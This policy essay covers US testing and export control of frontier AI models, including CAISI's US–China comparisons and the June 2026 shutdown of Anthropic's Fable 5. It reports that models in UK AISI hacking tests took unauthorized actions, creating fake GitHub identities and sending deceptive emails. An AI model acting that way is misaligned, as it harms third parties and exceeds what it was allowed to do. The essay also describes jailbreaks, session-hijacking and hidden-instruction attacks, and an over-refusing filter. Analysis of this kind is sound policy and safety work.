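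In a passage on free speech, the plan also recommends that CAISI study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and that NIST remove references to misinformation from its own guidance on AI risk. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* says the plan mandates evaluations of foreign systems. That is a little too strong, because the plan recommends them and calls for publication only "as appropriate".

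The White House's main argument for testing American models is that they are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing an unreleased American model also helps forecast what Chinese models will be able to do, and the capability lag between the two countries can be used to estimate when.

The plan does not connect the comparisons to particular decisions. It proposes a purchasing "toolbox" from which federal agencies could choose among AI models, which would be an obvious place to use CAISI's scores, but it does not mention them there or in its recommendations on chip export controls. To find out whether the comparisons have influenced anything, we have to look at what Congress and the agencies did afterwards.

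### The November 2026 House report

The best-documented case is *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026), which the committees' Republican chairmen published on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models "remain safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as cybersecurity.

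Here the committees use a government comparison in an official argument, but they go further than NIST's finding. NIST ranked GLM-5.3 against other open-weight models. The claim that it was comparable to Mythos Preview came from an American developer, evidently Anthropic. Even if that claim is right, GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview, so the committees' best example shortens the previously assumed lag by less than two months.

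Still, the committees were better off with NIST's finding than with a competitor's claims alone. CAISI's checks of Chinese developers' claims about their own models could help buyers in the same way. A company choosing a model for long programming jobs could have used the PortBench scores to discount Z.ai's claims, although there is no public evidence that any did.

The report used other measures for its economic findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. In the independent ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

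The committees examined three companies closely. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

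CAISI had warned application developers and consumers about DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship in September 2025. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that such findings help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" and objected to a reported order that CAISI stop publishing them. The warnings had no visible effect on the three companies. The committees found that companies were adopting Chinese models for their low cost, easy customization and good performance. CAISI has also never published an assessment devoted to Qwen, the model family Airbnb relies on. But the investigation looked at companies that use Chinese models, so it would have missed any company that read the warnings and chose a different model.

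Better coverage might make the warnings more useful. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A buyer would have to test for most of the remaining risks, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in an email. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

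### Early warning

If Chinese models develop the same capabilities as American ones after a lag, officials can estimate when a danger will spread by adding that lag to the date when it first appears in an American model. Banks and hospitals then have a rough deadline for repairing their systems.

Mythos Preview, launched on April 7, provides a partial check on this method. Adding CAISI's overall lag of eight months to the launch date gives early December, while adding the four-month lag for hacking gives early August. GLM-5.3 came out on August 14. If it matched Mythos Preview, the forecast based on the hacking lag would have been good, but CAISI did not publish that lag until July, leaving little time to act on it. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 had not yet reached Mythos Preview's level.

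A defender also needs to know what a model can do in absolute terms, because a model that trails the best ones can still help an attacker. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models had trailed the best American ones overall in every comparison CAISI published.

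### Bans on government use

The American government has restricted Chinese models in its own systems, but mainly because of who made them. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress barred any AI from DeepSeek or its backer High Flyer from Defense Department systems, whatever its test scores (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The act also lets the defense secretary extend the ban to other companies, such as ones based in China, if their AI poses a risk to national security. An evaluation could inform that judgment, but the section does not require one.

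In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. It published the order in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the department's reasons as mostly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its service collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the government wide access to companies' systems.

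The order adds that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking tests in 2025 had produced much more specific evidence on security. Bot Mutiny names three of the order's sources, none of which is a CAISI evaluation: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report, and a security firm's study of the DeepSeek app. But the order followed a recommendation from a federal procurement council, whose evidence may have included CAISI's work.

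In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), its chair, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies and cited the committee's own 2025 investigation. Other governments had reached the same decision without a comparison. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek seven months later.

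### Export controls and research funding

The case for export controls rests mainly on chips. In a separate report, the House Select Committee on China argues that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make enough advanced chips, and that lagging models are one result. In that argument, the lag is evidence that restricting chips works.

Officials can also use a shrinking lag to justify tighter controls, by saying that the existing ones leak. If they would tighten the controls whether the lag grew or shrank, the measurement is not informing their choice. The measurement would be more useful if officials stated in advance what change in the lag would mean the controls had failed.

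Officials also had estimates before CAISI published one. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee that China was "generally considered to be about seven months behind". He used the figure in an argument about Chinese theft of American technology. CAISI's estimate a month later, eight months, was little different but easier to examine.

Comparisons seem more likely to influence research funding. The House committees want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and their case depends on how far the existing ones trail China's. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. CAISI could show where American open models are weakest, which would help the government decide what to fund. It would not need access agreements for this, because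 anyone can download both countries' open models.

### Objections to ranking countries by their models

A model's score leaves out much of what makes a country strong in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that widespread use of Chinese open models may bring advantages that American companies cannot easily copy, even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. Factories and robots that run on the models produce data that developers can use to improve the next models.

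Computing power matters after training too. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other has enough to run 100,000. The models get the same test scores, but the first country can get ten times as much work done.

Defenders of the scores can reply that talent and chips go into training a model, so a score partly reflects them. CAISI's duties also include assessing adoption, but it has mostly used download counts, which are a poor measure. Under the Action Plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to compare how far each country's national security agencies have adopted AI tools. For military purposes, that comparison may be more informative than any test of models.

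Publishing an estimate of a country's lead in months could also encourage complacency or a race. Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" could encourage complacency, while the House chairmen's warnings could encourage a race. The lead has already become an argument against caution. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut the president's strategy. The dispute was over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to stay ahead of Chinese companies.

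Mahmood's testimony suggests that officials will use some estimate of the lag whether or not the government measures it. If CAISI stopped measuring, officials would have to rely on less careful sources, including developers such as DeepSeek, whose own results made the race look much closer. This seems a good answer to the charge that measurement creates the race, though regular publication probably does keep attention on the lag.

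Ranking countries can also take time from safety work, especially at an office as small as CAISI. The two overlap considerably, since a hacking test serves both. But the objection is strongest for the mathematics problems and abstract puzzles that counted toward the lag in May, because they may be weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

Some models are also hard to assign to one country. An American company built Composer 2 on a Chinese model. Google DeepMind, which has an agreement with CAISI, has its headquarters in London. Chinese developers have allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The House report also cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labeling companies sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year.

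For many decisions, though, legal control matters more than where the ideas came from. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department could do this because Anthropic is an American company. So a national ranking makes most sense as a comparison of the models each government could restrict. This approach works less well for open-weight models, which no government can recall.

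### A lag of four months or eight

Suppose an American developer has finished a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. Officials want the company to delay the public release while banks and power companies use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. The delay protects them only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, so the protected period is the length of the delay or the time until a Chinese open-weight model catches up, whichever is shorter.

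| Delay in months | Protected months if the lag is eight | Protected months if the lag is four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 |

If the American model's release were delayed by six months and the Chinese model lagged by four, the Chinese model would be available two months earlier. Attackers could use the Chinese model during those two months, while most American companies would still be waiting for the American one.

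The difference between a four-month lag and an eight-month lag changes the decision only if the repairs take between four and eight months. If the banks and power companies need three months, a three-month delay works with either lag, and if they need a year, neither lag gives them enough time. Officials should therefore find out how long the repairs will take before they argue about the lag.

Officials also need the right measure of the lag. An overall figure that includes mathematics is a poor guide here, and so is a backward-looking figure if the new model is much more capable than earlier ones. A different choice of tests could also move CAISI's estimate by about three months, which is most of the difference between a four-month lag and an eight-month lag.

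The case for a delay depends as much on how Chinese developers catch up as on how fast. The table assumes that they progress at the same speed whether or not the American company releases its model, which may be wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models to train their own. If Chinese developers need the released model to catch up, the lag starts at its release, and a six-month delay gives six months of protection with either lag.

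An export rule works more slowly. Suppose a tighter limit on chips began to affect Chinese developers after a year and then slowed their progress by 10%. Over the following year, they would make 10.8 months of progress instead of 12. If nothing else changed, the lag would grow by 1.2 months, from 4 to 5.2 months or from 8 to 9.2 months.

The rule gains the same 1.2 months in both cases, so a shorter lag strengthens the argument for it only if each month is worth more when the lead is small. That could be true if four months is barely enough for defenders to prepare. The 10% figure matters more than the lag, and officials cannot get it by comparing models. It depends on how many chips China can make or smuggle and on how much of its progress comes from chips rather than better methods or copying. Officials would also have to weigh the sales American chipmakers would lose and how China might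 retaliate.

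## Why developers take part and why they hold back

A developer loses sales during a delay that gives banks time to repair their systems, and under the American arrangements it can refuse the delay. Most of the leading American companies have agreed to some government testing anyway. The benefits to them are partly technical and partly political, and since June 2026 they have also had to consider what the government might do to a company it does not trust.

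### What a developer gains

The best-documented benefit is that skilled testers find flaws the company missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with an attack on the model itself, the flaws could have let an outsider take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic described several ways around its safeguards that CAISI and UK AISI had found, and said one had led it to restructure its defenses.

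These accounts come from the companies, which are more likely to publicize flaws they have fixed. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws in the released product, so the case is better evidence for testing in general than for testing before release.

There is no good public example of a developer gaining classified knowledge of threats through testing, because a company cannot describe what it learned. The benefit may also be smaller than it sounds, since Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's own experts do not necessarily have access to classified information.

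A good test result can reassure buyers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that CAISI researchers had tested the model's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A bank's security department would give more weight to that judgment from CAISI than from Anthropic's own staff, even though Anthropic published it.

Companies that take part can also influence the rules. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, and it listed the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices among its contacts.

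### What it risks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of delay. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners and delayed the public launch at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The public release followed 13 days later, on July 9. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

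UK AISI's tests in July 2026 produced an embarrassing finding for two companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during hacking tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had given them internet access and turned off important filters, so customers would not have had the same set-up, but people who read only the headline will not know that.

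No public case shows a model or a test result leaking from a government evaluator. The nearest example is the Commerce Department's confidential letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026, which Bloomberg published four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A letter is worth much less to a thief than a model's weights, but the example does little to reassure a company deciding whether to trust officials with secrets.

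The last risk is that voluntary testing becomes compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray warns that when most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, the framework tends to become the standard everyone is expected to meet, so a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

### A 30-day delay in numbers

A developer that cares only about money should take part if

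*pL* + *V* > *md* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that government testers find a serious flaw the company would have missed, and *L* is the loss the flaw would have caused. *V* is the value of credibility and influence. *m* is the profit lost per day of delay, *d* is the number of days, and *R* is the expected cost of leaks and bad publicity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10%, *L* is $600 million, *V* is $20 million, *m* is $3 million a day and *R* is $10 million. Taking part is then worth $60 million + $20 million = $80 million. With a 30-day delay, it costs $90 million + $10 million = $100 million, so the company stays out. It would take part if the delay were 23 days or less.

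The answer depends heavily on how many of the 30 days actually delay the release. If the company would have spent 20 of them on its own tests and launch preparations anyway, *d* is 10, the cost falls to $40 million, and taking part is easily worth it. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took the optimistic view, saying that a 30-day period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases".

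Later reports make that less likely. Nolan wrote that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less work to do during the review. The framework would also reportedly limit employees' access to the model during the review, so a company that uses its newest model to write its own software would lose some of that work, in addition to losing sales.

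### When silence looks bad

A company might take part even if testing costs more than it brings in directly, because of what people would think if it did not. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how this pressure can make every seller reveal the quality of its product.

Suppose five developers take a safety test and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know that all five took it, and any developer can prove its score at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each developer has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore gain by publishing. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and buyers can infer that it has the lowest score.

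Several steps of this argument fail when participation in AI testing or its results are secret. If the argument held, the government would hardly need to compel developers.

For every score to become public, buyers have to know who took the test. The White House has not named the companies in its framework, so a silent company may have done badly or may never have taken part. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having taken the test, and buyers cannot tell which ones did. If tested developers with scores of 20 or 40 stay silent, buyers will expect a silent developer to have a score of about 51, because most silent developers are untested and average 60. A developer with 40 therefore gains by staying silent, and the two lowest scores remain secret.

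Developers also need to be able to prove their results. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a company may not be free to publish its score even if officials share it with the company. It can announce that it took part, but so could a company that did badly.

Finally, everyone has to agree on what a good result is. A high score for resisting misuse pleases nearly everyone, but a high score for hacking may attract investors and alarm officials. When a company keeps quiet about its model's hacking ability, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is weak or so strong that the company fears restrictions.

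The argument is stronger when the audience is the government, which knows which developers have volunteered for testing and sees the results. Meta's absence from the CAISI agreements was conspicuous to officials.

### From 90 days to 30

In the spring of 2026, officials disagreed about whether testing should be voluntary. According to *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), some wanted mandatory vetting of every new model and others wanted to make vetting a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. Kahn reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

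Supporters of voluntary testing were ahead by May 8, when Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that did not require government approval. On May 19, the national cyber director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

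The remaining dispute was over how long the government could have a model before its release. One draft allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14, according to a CNN report relayed in NewKerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). In the invented example above, 14 days would cost the company a total of $52 million and 90 days would cost $280 million, compared with a gain of $80 million.

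Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington.

In Kahn's account, Sacks called Trump that day to argue against the order, although he had reportedly told officials earlier in the week that he would not oppose it. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with government testers since 2024, supported the draft. Musk's xAI had signed with CAISI only that month, and Zuckerberg's Meta had not signed. The companies with the most experience of testing therefore seem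 to have objected to it least. They may also have expected more say in how the testing worked.

Trump signed the final version privately on June 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive change, the cut from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) noticed a second change, that consultation with NIST now went through the commerce secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. That seems right about the text, but a cut of two-thirds is a large concession to a company concerned about timing.

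### The order of June 12, 2026

A week after the signing, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Anthropic had taken part in testing before the directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release.

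Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

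The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

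Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own office. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can tell a single company that it now needs a license, without first asking for public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal authorities in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence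 users in countries such as China and Russia.

The order covered people inside the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users only exchange text with it and never receive its weights. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

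The military intelligence rule also suited the order poorly, since the rule concerns particular countries and the order covered the whole world. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

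#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official's reason, reported in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), was that the government needed to strengthen its own systems first, which might take a few weeks.

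Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post, the company had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get its earlier Mythos model, then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

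Anthropic disputed the danger. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If so, taking Fable away from foreigners denied them little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's result is fairly strong evidence about the examples in the report, but weaker evidence about what someone could have done with more work on the same opening. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had reached the model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. The government published no evidence to settle the matter.

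Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection to this dispute.

#### How it ended

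On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or if circumstances changed.

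Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter refuses harmless programming requests more often. After the order, which was not part of the voluntary testing system, the company volunteered for more testing. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for government research.

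### What the order implies for a developer's candor

The case gives developers only some reason to reveal less. Amazon gave the warning, and it could have found the jailbreak whether or not Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, but no public evidence suggests that the results of its voluntary tests were used against it.

Anthropic's public candor may have hurt it more. It had said repeatedly that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take any gap in Fable's safeguards seriously. Kahn reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as the earlier Mythos model in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, yet the government had not given the same scrutiny to OpenAI's plans to widen access.

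CAISI's possible role in export controls is another worry for developers. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department handled assessment, and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not make clear what CAISI had concluded about Fable before the order. If CAISI's findings can support an export control, a developer that shares a model may be providing evidence against itself. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that companies may stop sharing for this reason, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what they volunteer.

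Developers also take a risk by not participating. Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

Both risks can be added to the earlier example, in which taking part brought $80 million and cost $100 million. Suppose an order like the one in June would cost the company $500 million. If staying out makes such an order five percentage points more likely, the benefit of taking part rises by $25 million to $105 million, which exceeds the cost, so the company joins. If sharing its results makes an order five points more likely instead, the benefit falls to $55 million and the company has more reason to stay out.

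A company facing both risks will probably take part but be careful about what it shows. It might offer the version meant for customers and withhold the one without safeguards.

An order also reduces trust abroad. According to an article in Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors would have had to consider the risk of the government switching off the company's main product again.

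### Developers outside the room

Smaller developers complain instead that they may not be able to take part. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework in August 2026, although some smaller companies attended the wider meeting. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so companies that make them do not know whether they could submit one.

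Companies excluded from the testing benefit by avoiding the delay while they try to catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, buyers should not think worse of a company for reporting no test results if it had no chance to take the test. Buyers who have never seen the framework's rules may do so anyway.

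Small companies that do get in would find a review more expensive relative to their size. Suppose it takes $2 million of staff time and equipment. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $20 million. Ropes & Gray points out that the trusted partner system could widen the gap, because some companies would get the strongest models before their competitors. The firm adds that a foreign developer might have trouble at home if it gave an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

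### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Under a voluntary system, a developer can ignore a bad result. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that if the company and the government still disagree when the 30-day review ends, the company can apparently release the model anyway, though it may fear retaliation. The center wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge. The European Union already has compulsory powers over such models.

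Requiring testing could also make it cheaper for each company, because much of the cost of a delay comes from losing customers to competitors. If every American developer had to wait 30 days, the daily loss in the example might fall from $3 million to $1 million. The total cost would then be $40 million, half the $80 million gain. American developers could still lose customers to Chinese developers, who would not have to wait.

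A statute could also restrain the government. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials publish their criteria for restricting a model, and that BIS act only on a written finding from CAISI. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Days before Anthropic received the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its call for binding rules afterwards. Its critics, including Sacks, see such calls as an attempt to shape regulation to the company's advantage.

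The public seems to favor compulsion. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Kahn cites, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a poll from a neutral organization would be better evidence.

Opponents argue that mandatory review would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The June order gave them another argument by showing how officials might use a power to block. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, points out that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government could switch off a model every time someone reports one. A law with a high threshold would address some of these objections. But no known method makes a model immune to jailbreaks, so a law that required perfect safeguards would amount to a ban.

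Testing might also be worse if it were compulsory. Developers now lend staff, explain their systems and often supply versions with fewer safeguards, but a company under legal orders might provide only what the law required. A mandatory system would also need far more testers. If the law forbade a release until CAISI had finished, any shortage of staff there would delay some company's release.

The present system is formally voluntary, but the government can still use export controls, so it has some of the drawbacks of both voluntary and mandatory systems. The government cannot count on seeing a dangerous model, and a developer that cooperates cannot know what would lead officials to restrict it. A narrow law with published criteria would probably be better for both. One bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors,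 told Nolan's readers that the work belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security agencies.

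## Who may see the models and the results

Even a civilian agency that welcomes scrutiny could not publish everything it holds. A body such as CAISSI may have a company's model weights, some of its trade secrets, private test questions, and findings about a model's dangerous capabilities. Spies, competitors, developers and criminals want different parts of this material, so a safeguard that protects the weights may not protect the questions.

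### Weights, trade secrets, questions and findings

The developer holds the model's weights, and the government has a copy only if the developer provides one. The main threat is theft by foreign intelligence services and criminals. Nobody could take back stolen weights, so the surest safeguard is not to make a second copy. Testers who use an online interface hold only an access key, which the developer can cancel.

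Attackers can also steal the keys that testers use to access models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been much more valuable to attackers.

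The government also has a program to help developers protect their own copies of the models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the NSA, the Pentagon and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI.

Trade secrets include a model's design, its training data and methods, and how much computing power the developer used. Testers learn some of these by talking to the engineers. Competitors are the main threat, and a few pages of notes could be enough for them. A tester might also take a job with a competitor and remember what the engineers said. Encryption can't prevent that, so developers rely on nondisclosure agreements and limit who hears what. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a program for outside testers in November 2026, also includes rules on conflicts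 of interest and cooling-off periods.

The developer of the model under test is the party most likely to get the evaluation body's test questions. It can spoil the test without intending to cheat, if its servers log the questions and someone later adds the log to the training data. Testers can prevent this by running the model on their own machines, or they can get the developer to promise not to keep the logs. A list of questions about weapons would also show an enemy what the government thinks is hard to work out.

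Both the government and the developer usually know the findings, and the risk of sharing them depends on how detailed they are. Suppose a model breaks into 60% of the programs in a hacking test. A criminal could use that score to choose a model, but could learn from a transcript how to get past the model's safeguards, at least until the developer fixes them. Other findings, such as evidence that a model often lies to users, could embarrass the developer without helping any attacker. Developers and officials may be tempted to call those findings a security matter too.

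### What American law protects

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides for "appropriate" protection of what a developer hands over. The full order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists subjects such as confidentiality, use and nondisclosure but leaves the details to the framework, which only participating companies can read. The clause applies only to access under Section 3, so a developer that gives a model to CAISSI under an access agreement depends on that agreement's terms.

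Older laws apply regardless of the agreements' terms. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information it got from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Model weights and training methods should easily meet that standard.

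The exemption only permits an agency to withhold such material, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the act. A company can still ask a court to stop an unlawful release by an agency.

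A company may be able to get compensation if the government discloses its secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had given the government secret data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the data were property, and that the government could owe compensation if it had explicitly promised confidentiality and then disclosed them. A developer therefore has good reason to get a promise of confidentiality in writing, even though the executive order creates no enforceable rights.

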